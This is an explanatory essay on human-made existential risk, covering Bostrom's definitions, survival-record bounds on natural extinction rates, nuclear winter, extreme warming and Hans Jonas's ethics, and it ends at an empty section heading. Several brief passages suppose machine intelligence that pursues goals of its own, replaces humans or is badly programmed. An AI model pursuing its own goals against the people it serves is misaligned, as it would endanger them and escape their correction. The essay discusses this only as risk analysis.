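# Human-made existential risk from biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence

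## What is an existential risk, and when is it of human making?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An event that causes either outcome is called an existential catastrophe. Possible causes include natural events, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and anthropogenic ones (those arising from human activity), such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. Many researchers in the field think that the anthropogenic risks are now far greater than the natural ones, and that the worst come from technologies that are not yet fully developed. They usually name advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (a proposed way of building complex products by placing molecules with atomic precision) and machine intelligence.

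The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) refers to "premature" extinction and the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable" development.

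The word "premature" in the definition excludes the case where humanity dies out after achieving what it could. "Desirable" requires a judgement about which futures are worth having. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report a complaint by Cremer and Kemp that Bostrom's picture of a good future owes much to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond present human biology, and that most people alive today would probably not share it. The definition may therefore reflect the preferences of a small group. The complaint has force against the "lost potential" half of the definition but very little against the extinction half.

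A global catastrophe, in the narrower sense, harms people worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover. Bostrom's examples from 2002 include a conventional world war, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a later estimate that more than two billion people could die in such a nuclear war, though another modelling team expects less soot in the atmosphere and a milder outcome. Even the higher death toll, about a quarter of humanity, would not make the war an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

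To justify drawing the line there, Bostrom relies on a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the first war, since civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite. Parfit's ranking depends on giving weight to people who do not yet exist, but a reader who gives them none can still use the definition. The death toll alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential, since a war that killed 99% of people would also qualify if the survivors never recovered. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Oxford centre where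 Bostrom worked, compares such an outcome to one person receiving a life sentence or suffering severe brain damage.

### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom's 2013 classification is based on "technological maturity", by which he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching that level. An example from the 2002 paper is a genetically engineered virus with high mortality and a latency long enough that it could spread widely before anyone noticed.

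In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilization might collapse for good, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off. A world regime could cause the last outcome by blocking technological change and using surveillance and neurochemical control to make its overthrow impossible.

In *flawed realization*, humanity reaches maturity, but the result is dismal and cannot be repaired. Bostrom imagines intelligent machines that replace people but have no conscious experience. Their world would be rich and capable, but arguably no one would be there to benefit from it.

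In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom sets this class aside for practical purposes, because people today can do nothing about it except reach maturity well.

Bostrom's scheme is weighted toward anthropogenic risk. Flawed realization requires mature technology, so humans would cause practically every catastrophe of that kind. Counting it as evidence that most existential risk is anthropogenic is therefore partly circular. Extinction is a fairer test, since both human actions and natural events such as asteroid impacts can cause it. The scheme also doesn't support a simple anti-technology position, because Bostrom would count a permanent halt to development as an existential catastrophe.

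### What "probability" means here

No existential catastrophe has ever occurred, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past frequency. Bostrom therefore uses "probability" to mean credence, the degree to which an ideally reasonable observer should believe the event will happen, given the evidence available now.

He illustrates this with a cave that is in fact empty, although a traveller outside cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. The cave is unsafe for that traveller in the sense that matters for the decision, and staying out is rational if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit. A one-in-a-hundred chance of meeting a lion is not worth taking for some shade, but it probably is for shelter from a blizzard.

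On this view, a risk can rise or fall while the world outside stays the same. If the traveller finds fresh paw prints, the risk goes up, though the lion's presence or absence has not changed. Bostrom's historical example is the first atomic explosion, which raised some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people deciding in 1945 did not know this, so Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk.

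Credence means how strongly a reasonable observer should believe something. This definition rules out treating every vivid fear as a probability, but it gives no way to settle a dispute between two reasonable observers who interpret the same thin evidence differently. The claim that most existential risk is human-made is about what such an observer should believe, and observation can only test it indirectly.

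### A virus on an aeroplane

A natural risk is one that would exist without human activity. An anthropogenic risk arises from human activity, whether or not anyone intends the harm. An asteroid on a collision course is natural and a nuclear war is anthropogenic, but disease is harder to classify. Suppose a virus passes from an animal to a person in a remote district, with no laboratory involved, and airliners carry it to every continent within days. The virus would have existed without air travel, but it might not have caused a pandemic.

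Writers in the field have not settled whether a natural disease that spreads with the help of human activity counts as a human-made risk. Bostrom included "naturally occurring disease" in his 2002 list of ways to go extinct, and observed that travel, the food trade and city life all help a new infection to spread. Later in the same paper, he left disease off his list of significant risks that human activity does not produce, without giving a reason. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss natural pandemics among threats "caused or closely linked to human activity". *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk, and treats this case as borderline.

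The natural pathogens that European colonists carried to the Americas are a precedent of sorts. Koch and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, estimate that the resulting epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population.

It is sensible to split the risk from a new pathogen into a natural part, which would exist in a world without modern transport, and an anthropogenic part, which modern transport adds. The split matters because humanity's record of survival is evidence only about the natural part. Our ancestors lived through new diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, but never in a population connected by aircraft. Modern life also reduces the risk, through medicine and through the number and spread of people, and it isn't obvious whether the overall effect is to raise or lower it. For extinction in particular, the classification probably matters little, because ÓhÉigeartaigh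 and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic would be the primary cause.

Some researchers would extend the difficulty to every natural hazard. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, the distinction between natural and human-made risks is blurry because civilization plays a role in so many natural ones. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the risks from large eruptions and impacts have grown as societies have become more complex. This seems right about global catastrophes. An eruption that halted shipping and cut power could starve cities that depend on both. But to cause extinction, a hazard must also kill the people who never depended on ships or power stations, so interdependence alone blurs the distinction less for extinction risks.

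### Accident, misuse and structure

Human-made risks vary widely, and it helps to classify them by how human action leads to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that analysts of artificial intelligence mostly sorted dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. They argued that this leaves out structural risk, which is harm that comes from competition and incentives that no single actor controls. The distinction also applies to other technologies.

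Their example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war that many scholars regard as largely defensive in motive. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. If one person behaving better, such as a more careful engineer or a less malicious user, would have greatly reduced a danger, accident or misuse describes it well, but if the danger would have stayed much the same, the cause is structural.

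Real cases often fit more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore treats structural risk as overlapping with the other two categories.

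Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion beneath *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post, one commenter places negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that "accident" can already carry blame, as it does when people hold Boeing responsible for the 737 MAX crashes. A nuclear war could start by accident and still have structural and deliberate causes. Bostrom points out that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a constant danger of accidental war, and that a state may deliberately keep its forces risky to make a threat more frightening.

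### How the idea grew

According to Bostrom, people faced almost no significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century, apart from the rare large asteroid or comet, and certainly none that they could do anything about. That changed with the first atomic test in 1945. Before the test, Robert Oppenheimer, scientific leader of the Manhattan Project, ordered a study of whether the explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Bostrom suggests that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of a risk of human extinction. The Cold War arsenals then created a much larger and more lasting danger. President Kennedy reportedly once estimated the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even.

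Philosophers took up the general question later. John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) covers both the science and the ethics of human extinction, and Bostrom drew on it heavily. By 2002, when Bostrom named the wider category of existential risk, a controversy over an essay by Bill Joy had already drawn attention to the dangers of new technology. Bostrom included futures in which humanity survives but spoils its prospects, and he treated nuclear war and asteroids as preludes to the dangers of technologies still to come. The following year Martin Rees published *Our Final Hour*, whose subtitle lists "terror, error, and environmental disaster" as threats. These are quite close to misuse, accident and structural harm. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk, but the literature has since grown to include several books and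 edited volumes.

### The claim

In its 2013 form, Bostrom's claim about where the danger lies has three parts:

1. Most existential risk in the foreseeable future is anthropogenic.
2. Most of the biggest risks seem to come from future technological breakthroughs that may greatly extend our power over the external world or over our own biology.
3. As that power grows, so does the scale of its possible consequences, both intended and unintended.

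The statement about anthropogenic risk is comparative, so it could be true even if the total risk were small. Evidence that natural extinction is very unlikely in any given century gives it some support, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe their result as only an indirect and partial test of it. The statement about future technologies is more speculative. Bostrom says only that the risks "seem to be" linked to breakthroughs, and he accepts that no rigorous method can give many of them a precise probability. He also says that the good consequences of growing power increase along with the bad ones, so growing power does not by itself imply that humanity becomes less safe. A critic could accept that nature poses little threat over the next hundred years and still doubt that machines and organisms nobody has made are more dangerous than existing nuclear weapons.

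## Why is most existential risk thought to come from human activity?

Bostrom begins by noting that humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one of them wiped it out in the next hundred. It has survived dangers of its own making for decades at most, and it has no record at all with technologies that nobody has built yet. This short record offers less reassurance, but it doesn't by itself show that most of the risk is human-made. That conclusion also requires an estimate of natural risk based on the past, and a positive reason to think human activity is more dangerous. The estimate needs surprisingly little data, but the positive reason is much harder to supply.

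### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate natural risk from the length of time humanity has survived. That record reflects every natural hazard, including any that scientists have yet to identify. The more obvious method is to list the hazards, estimate how often each would cause extinction, and add up the results. They avoid it because the individual probabilities are very uncertain and nobody could be confident that the list was complete.

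Their model assumes that humans have a constant probability of extinction per year, μ. This is a simplification, but it fits the fossil records of many groups reasonably well, and if the true rate varied, the same calculation bounds its average. The probability of surviving at least t years is then e^(−μt). Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so t can be rounded to 200,000.

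Each possible value of μ gives a probability of surviving for 200,000 years, which statisticians call the likelihood of that rate. At the paper's baseline rate of 1 in 100 million a year, the likelihood is 99.8%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, it is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. The record is strong evidence against any rate whose likelihood is tiny compared with the baseline's, and the only remaining choice is how tiny it has to be.

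For a relative likelihood of one in a million, the calculation is:

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.000001, so μ = 13.8 / 200,000 = 0.000069

That is roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. The 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. A less demanding cut-off of one in ten replaces it with 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, and gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. The risk over a century is 1 − e^(−100μ), which comes to about 0.7% at the one-in-a-million cut-off and 0.1% at the one-in-ten cut-off. Longer records give tighter limits:

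| Start of the record | Years survived | Limit at one in ten, per year (per century) | Limit at one in a million, per year (per century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 14,000 (0.7%) |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.4%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.2%) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

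The lower rows need more caution because the Moroccan skulls may have some more primitive features, and because a genus can outlive several of its species, as *Homo* has. The survival of a genus is therefore weaker evidence about any one species.

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far below them. A relative likelihood of one in ten also doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the limit is wrong. Someone who began with a strong conviction that natural risk was high could still believe, after seeing the same record, that the rate is above the limit. Most people have no such conviction, so the record should make them fairly confident that the rate is below it.

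The limits also assume that natural risks have stayed constant or fallen since prehistory. Even if modern life has made a natural hazard worse, the limits still restrict which estimates of its risk are reasonable. For natural disease to have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing extinction now, modern conditions must have multiplied the original risk by at least 14, or by 870 on the tightest limit, which would make nearly all of the current risk human-made.

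### Would survivors always find a safe past?

Bostrom himself raised the main objection in 2002. If natural disasters wiped out life on most Earth-like planets before intelligent beings evolved, the beings who did evolve would still all look back on a long unbroken past. He therefore warned against inferring from past survival that humanity is resilient, and said that he based his claim about human-made risk on considering the dangers directly. He left open whether the survival record added any support. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted that survival alone cannot rule out that something sterilizes the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years and that Earth has been very lucky.

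This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only survivors can examine it. To see how far it could distort their limits, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add one event to the model, "observerhood", the point at which humans become able to study their own past. It could represent the arrival of language, writing or science. They then ask how probable a 200,000-year record is, given that humans reached this point before dying out. That probability depends on how observerhood arrives, which they model in four ways.

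In the simplest model, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, as it might if language came from a single lucky mutation. The limits hardly change if it tends to arrive quickly, and loosen only up to a point if it tends to arrive slowly. In the extreme case, where it arrives almost infinitely slowly, the likelihood of a rate μ rises from e^(−μt) to e^(−μt) × (1 + μt). This raises the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 51,000, a factor of 1.7, and the one-in-a-million limit by a factor of only 1.2.

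The bias stays small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to evolve. In a world where humans typically die out after 1,000 years but need a million years, on average, to become observers, almost every such species dies out first. The few that succeed typically do so within about 1,000 years, because slower ones are already extinct. Their scientists would find about a thousand years of human fossils, whereas ours find 200,000 years, so we are very unlikely to live in such a world.

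The second version lets the chance of observers appearing grow over time, perhaps because populations grow, and the third requires several steps in sequence. With only two steps, the survivors would still see a past of about 2,000 years, so the reasoning holds. With many steps, observers tend to appear late and the bias becomes serious. But at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, it would take about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record unsurprising, and observers would then have less than a 0.02% chance of appearing within the first 100,000 years.

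In the fourth version, the time observerhood takes, τ, is fixed rather than random. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If humans always need 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of the record count, and at a relative likelihood of one in ten they exclude only extinction rates above about 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century. If humans need the full 200,000 years, the record excludes nothing. The bound doesn't apply to this version because no species can produce observers early by chance, so every observer has at least τ years of survival behind them, whatever the extinction rate.

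Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the fixed-time model is implausible because practically every biological and cultural process involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the model's own formula gives humanity about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone willing to accept such an unlikely outcome should also allow some chance that observers appear early. They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed schedule. This evidence is suggestive at best, because painting and toolmaking are much less advanced than dating fossils, and all human groups may have needed most of the 200,000 years to become able to date fossils.

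A more radical reply is that there is no bias to correct. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines a scientist on Mars, whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She sees that humans have lasted 200,000 years and concludes that their natural extinction rate is low. A human scientist has the same information, plus the knowledge that "I am the human", which is irrelevant to how often species die out.

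He objects that the four models take it as given that humans became observers, when that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Scientists know that humans became observers at some point and still exist. The probability of both together is e^(−μt) multiplied by the probability that observers have appeared by now, given that humans have lasted this long. That second factor is the same for every value of μ, so it cancels when comparing rates, and the original limits return. The same argument applies to the fixed-time model.

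Thomas applies similar reasoning to an influential example from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), a version of a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In the example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Only 1 in 11 of the periods that people survive contains an eruption, so survivors seem to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the chance of lasting even 20 periods in such a world is about 1 in 156,000, so people who have lasted that long have strong evidence that they live somewhere safer. This evidence cancels the apparent underestimate, so the frequency of eruptions they observe is a fair guide to the danger.

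Thomas's argument seems strong, though he expects some philosophers to reject one of its premises, the one about how to reason when a chance event affects how many people will exist. The dispute matters little in the simplest model, where the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of less than two. The limits fail only for someone who rejects Thomas's argument and also believes that observers take a nearly fixed time to appear.

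### Evidence from elsewhere

Even that person can look at evidence that depends less directly on human survival, such as the extinctions of other mammals. Whether another mammal species died out ten million years ago has little to do with whether people exist today to find its fossils.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report fossil-based estimates of mammal extinction rates as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 0.02% a century for a single species. Methods based on genetic family trees give much lower rates, though other researchers have criticized them. Our closest relatives seem to have died out faster than typical mammals. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, though *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million. Both sets of figures support the limits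 based on 200,000 years of human survival, but they support the tightest limit, 1 in 870,000 a year, less strongly because the highest mammal estimate exceeds it. Modern humans are probably safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live across a wide range and eat a varied diet. Some of the hominin extinctions may not have been natural, since our ancestors probably caused a few of them.

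The frequency of natural disasters is another check. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are more frequent. One recent estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occurs every 17,000 years. That is about five times as often as the 1-in-87,000 limit would allow if every such eruption caused extinction, which is clearly not the case. The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, was once thought to have nearly wiped out humanity, and *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* mentions a speculative claim that it left only about 1,000 people alive. Later evidence suggests otherwise, as people in South Africa thrived before and after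 the eruption, and most of the other great apes show no population crash at the time.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided their own objection for events that would sterilize the whole planet. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction reached their part of the universe. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred from this, with 99.9% confidence, that natural events sterilize a habitable planet no more than about once per billion years. This limit does not cover disasters that would kill humanity but not other life, or most disasters that human technology could cause.

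### What a low natural risk leaves open

So the claim that natural risk is low holds up well, at least for extinction. If that risk is below 0.1% a century, human activity needs to add only slightly more than 0.1% to account for most of the total. But showing that human-made risk is high in absolute terms takes separate evidence.

Humanity's survival for 200,000 years, mostly as hunter-gatherers, is also poor evidence about whether natural hazards could cause civilization to collapse for good. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that deep history offers little insight into the risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards today, and that pandemics, near-Earth objects and space weather could all turn out to be large risks. The short record of civilization partly supports this. Civilization is perhaps 5,000 years old, and excluding rates of collapse that would have given it less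 than a one in ten chance of lasting that long rules out only those above 4.5% a century. But nature could be the main source of existential risk only if such a collapse were also permanent, which the institute's argument does not establish.

The same method gives only a weak limit on human-made risk. The nuclear age began in 1945, 81 years ago, and no existential catastrophe has followed. Setting e^(−81μ) equal to 0.1 gives μ = 2.3 / 81, or 0.028. At a relative likelihood of one in ten, the record therefore excludes only rates above about 2.8% a year, and a rate of 2.8% would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe over a century. At a rate of 1% a year, there would still have been a 44% chance of no catastrophe in those 81 years. Even the 2.8% limit may be too low, since the arsenals of the late 1940s were too small to threaten everyone, and there is no record at all for machines and organisms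 that don't exist yet.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation as positive evidence that human activity poses the greater risk. It starts from Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk, and more than 250 times their tightest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption and Kennedy's estimate is known secondhand, from his brother's memoir. Also, if no other year had been dangerous, the risk from 1962 spread over 81 years would average about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the limits based on 200,000 years of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that judgements about human-made risk depend far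 more on speculation than those about natural risk. Better judgements require looking at what particular dangers could do, beginning with the two that already exist.

### Nuclear winter

The explosions in a nuclear war would kill people mainly in and around the targets. The threat to everyone else comes chiefly from smoke. In the 1980s several scientists proposed that burning cities could darken the sky enough to cause a "nuclear winter". In 2021 the US Congress ordered a fresh review of the evidence, which appeared in June 2025 as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It sets out the proposed chain of events, leaving aside radioactive fallout:

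1. The heat of an explosion ignites buildings and vegetation kilometres away, while the blast starts further fires among the rubble.
2. Where there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of rising air that carries soot upward.
3. Soot that stays in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out fairly quickly. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, because the air at that height mixes little vertically and is above the rain. The soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and lifts it higher.
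4. Less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light.
5. Crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

Scientists have disputed how bad this would be for four decades. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the argument back to the astrophysicist Carl Sagan, who thought that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own country, and the physicist Edward Teller, who said the uncertainties were too great to know. Large studies in the later 1980s moderated the most extreme forecasts but kept the general conclusion. In 2007, researchers found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with their much-reduced arsenals, could cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. Xia and colleagues (2022), whose estimate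 for a war between India and Pakistan was two billion deaths, put the toll of a US–Russian war at more than five billion.

Scientists at the US weapons laboratories, such as Reisner and colleagues (2019), are generally more sceptical of nuclear winter. The two camps largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause severe cooling, but they disagree about how much would get there. Ross attributes the disagreement partly to institutional interests, because the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture that the prospect of nuclear winter would undermine. He may be right about each side's motives, but they aren't evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

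The National Academies did no modelling and mostly declined to say which studies are more credible. They found that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than anyone has today, and that some assumed each side would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. They also found that nobody knows how well modern cities would burn, whether collapsed buildings burn like standing ones, or how much of the soot rain would remove as it rose. Uncertainty is greatest for the fires and their emissions, and for the human response, and it accumulates from each step to the next. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, but it will have to work with the same poor data on urban fires.

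Even the higher death tolls are well short of extinction, since five billion deaths would leave about three billion people. The toll would also depend on how people adapted. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview on the blog Existential Crunch, describes work on "resilient foods" that could partly replace ordinary harvests, but notes that researchers still need pilot field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions. A society in the middle of a nuclear war might not manage the switch, but extinction would require practically every community on Earth to fail.

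In 2002, Bostrom nonetheless placed nuclear holocaust second in his rough ranking of the ways intelligent life on Earth could go extinct, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and ahead of badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. He reasoned that nobody could be sure a nuclear war would leave survivors, that its climatic effects were poorly understood, and that future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023, but the number could rise again.

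### Extreme warming

Climate change works more slowly, and its likely outcomes include droughts, floods, famines and deaths on a very large scale. Whether it could cause extinction depends on much less likely outcomes. The standard measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level. In its latest full assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C. That makes the worst scenarios less probable than they had looked, though values outside the range are still possible.

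Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a much more alarming figure from the economist Martin Weitzman, who suggested in 2009 that there was a 1% chance of 20 °C of warming. That much warming would make most of the planet too hot for people to survive. But the figure was a rough guess about the far end of the distribution of possible warming, and it predates the newer evidence on climate sensitivity, so it can't support much of an argument today.

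Very high emissions raise more specific concerns. Schneider and colleagues (2019) modelled the low clouds that shade large parts of the oceans and found that these clouds could break up at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times the present concentration, adding another 8 °C of warming. They stress that the result is uncertain. Thawing permafrost could also release methane, and parts of the climate system may have tipping points beyond which a change sustains itself. Nobody can therefore rule out warming far beyond the central forecasts, although none of these possibilities is a worked-out path to extinction.

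Bostrom's 2002 ranking placed runaway warming last, partly because he hoped technology could counteract it before it became truly dangerous. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who have each argued in books that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority, also conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Kemp and colleagues (2022) reply that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Their complaint has some force, because a lack of studies describing a catastrophe is weak evidence against one when few people have looked.

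### Why both usually rank below future technologies

Nuclear winter and extreme warming could each kill more people than any event in history, so either would qualify as a global catastrophe. Many authors still rank them below technologies that nobody has fully developed as existential risks, mostly because the last few million people would be so hard to kill. Humans live in deserts, in the Arctic and on remote islands, and eat almost anything. Cold and heat make all these places harder to live in, but an engineered organism that spreads from host to host, or a machine that pursues a goal of its own, might in principle reach people wherever they are. The existing dangers also have rough physical limits, such as the number of cities that could burn in a nuclear war, while the limits for technologies that don't exist yet are unknown.

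An obvious objection is that this compares a physical process that scientists have studied and found survivable with an imagined one that has never been tested. The imagined threat can look worse simply because its limits are unknown. Bostrom replies, correctly, that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible, but this doesn't show that the unquantified risk is larger.

Other critics object to ranking hazards one at a time. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2024) argue that early work in the field concentrated on hazards and neglected how a fragile global system could amplify them. Several of the great mass extinctions seem to have involved multiple stresses at once, and a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to contain a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. On this view, climate change matters less for the deaths it causes directly than because it makes war more likely and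 recovery harder. These interactions are real, but many of them strengthen the case that the danger is human-made, since nuclear war and climate change are human-made too. They are mainly a reason not to treat future technology as a separate and larger category of risk.

The existential risk from existing dangers depends largely on whether civilization would recover from a collapse. Bostrom pointed out that the most accessible coal, oil and minerals would already be gone, which could stop survivors from industrializing again. He also noted that they might inherit plenty of information about how the lost technology worked. Nobody has tested which of these would matter more. If recovery is unlikely, weapons that have existed for decades should rank much higher among existential risks.

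## Why does greater technological power make errors costlier?

Societies have mostly made technology safe by using it, seeing what went wrong and correcting the fault. That method needs people who survive the failure and can still act on what they learned. The worry about growing technological power is that it makes possible errors that leave nobody in that position. The argument has four steps:

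1. Technology enlarges the reach of a single act.
2. People's ability to foresee the effects of their acts does not grow as fast.
3. Some errors therefore pass from recoverable to unrecoverable.
4. An unrecoverable error teaches nothing to those it destroys.

The argument doesn't require people to be more careless than their ancestors or to intend harm. But it does rest on the easily overlooked assumption that the ability to detect and repair damage won't grow as fast as the ability to cause it. If it did, people with imperfect foresight would make larger mistakes as their power grew, but they would still recover from them.

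In 2002, Bostrom argued that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, limiting the damage and learning from it, because humanity would get no second attempt after an existential catastrophe. He observed that people's instincts and institutions for handling danger developed through long experience of dangerous animals, wars, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, all of which humanity as a whole survived and could adjust to. With existential risks, people would have to anticipate new threats and act against them in advance, accepting the moral and economic sacrifices. He also doubted that anyone would be frightened enough to do this, since nobody has ever seen such a disaster.

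Nick Beckstead and six co-authors, including Bostrom, applied the same reasoning to governments in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). Risks tend to attract attention after something has gone wrong. A government facing a risk with no past cases has no lessons to apply, and it may also have little time to respond. The United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs.

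### Jonas on power and responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar view from ethics nearly three decades before Bostrom. His *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how people plough the earth, cross the sea and trap animals, and assumes that none of this does the earth or the sea lasting harm. Jonas argued that older moral codes shared this assumption. They dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended effects of a well-meant act. Human power had a short reach, so it "did not call for a long arm of predictive knowledge".

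Jonas thought that modern technology had ended that arrangement. Its effects spread across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later generations act in very different conditions, and earlier experience gives them little guidance. If people are responsible for whatever they have power over, they are now responsible for the whole biosphere and for whether there will be human beings in the future. They also have a duty to find out what their acts will do. Jonas believed that they could not fully meet this duty, because their ability to predict lags behind the technical knowledge that gives them power, and that acting responsibly therefore includes admitting ignorance.

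Jonas proposed a rule that people should act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He addressed it to public policy, since the effects that worried him come from what whole societies do. The rule doesn't follow from Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction. A generation could consistently choose its own happiness even if that meant there would be no later generations. Jonas concluded that the duty to keep humanity going needs a separate foundation, which he thought could only be metaphysical.

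In a later book, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas turned the rule into a prohibition on ever staking humanity's existence on the outcome of an action. Taken literally, this is too strict to guide anyone, because almost any large policy has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, and so does rejecting it. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), Huw Price and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly note that once geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) is available, doing nothing is also a decision.

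Jonas asserted more than he demonstrated that prediction lags behind power. His main evidence was that people discovered how vulnerable nature was only after they had damaged it. This fairly described the environmental problems of his time, but it doesn't establish that the gap must persist or grow.

### What extends an error's reach

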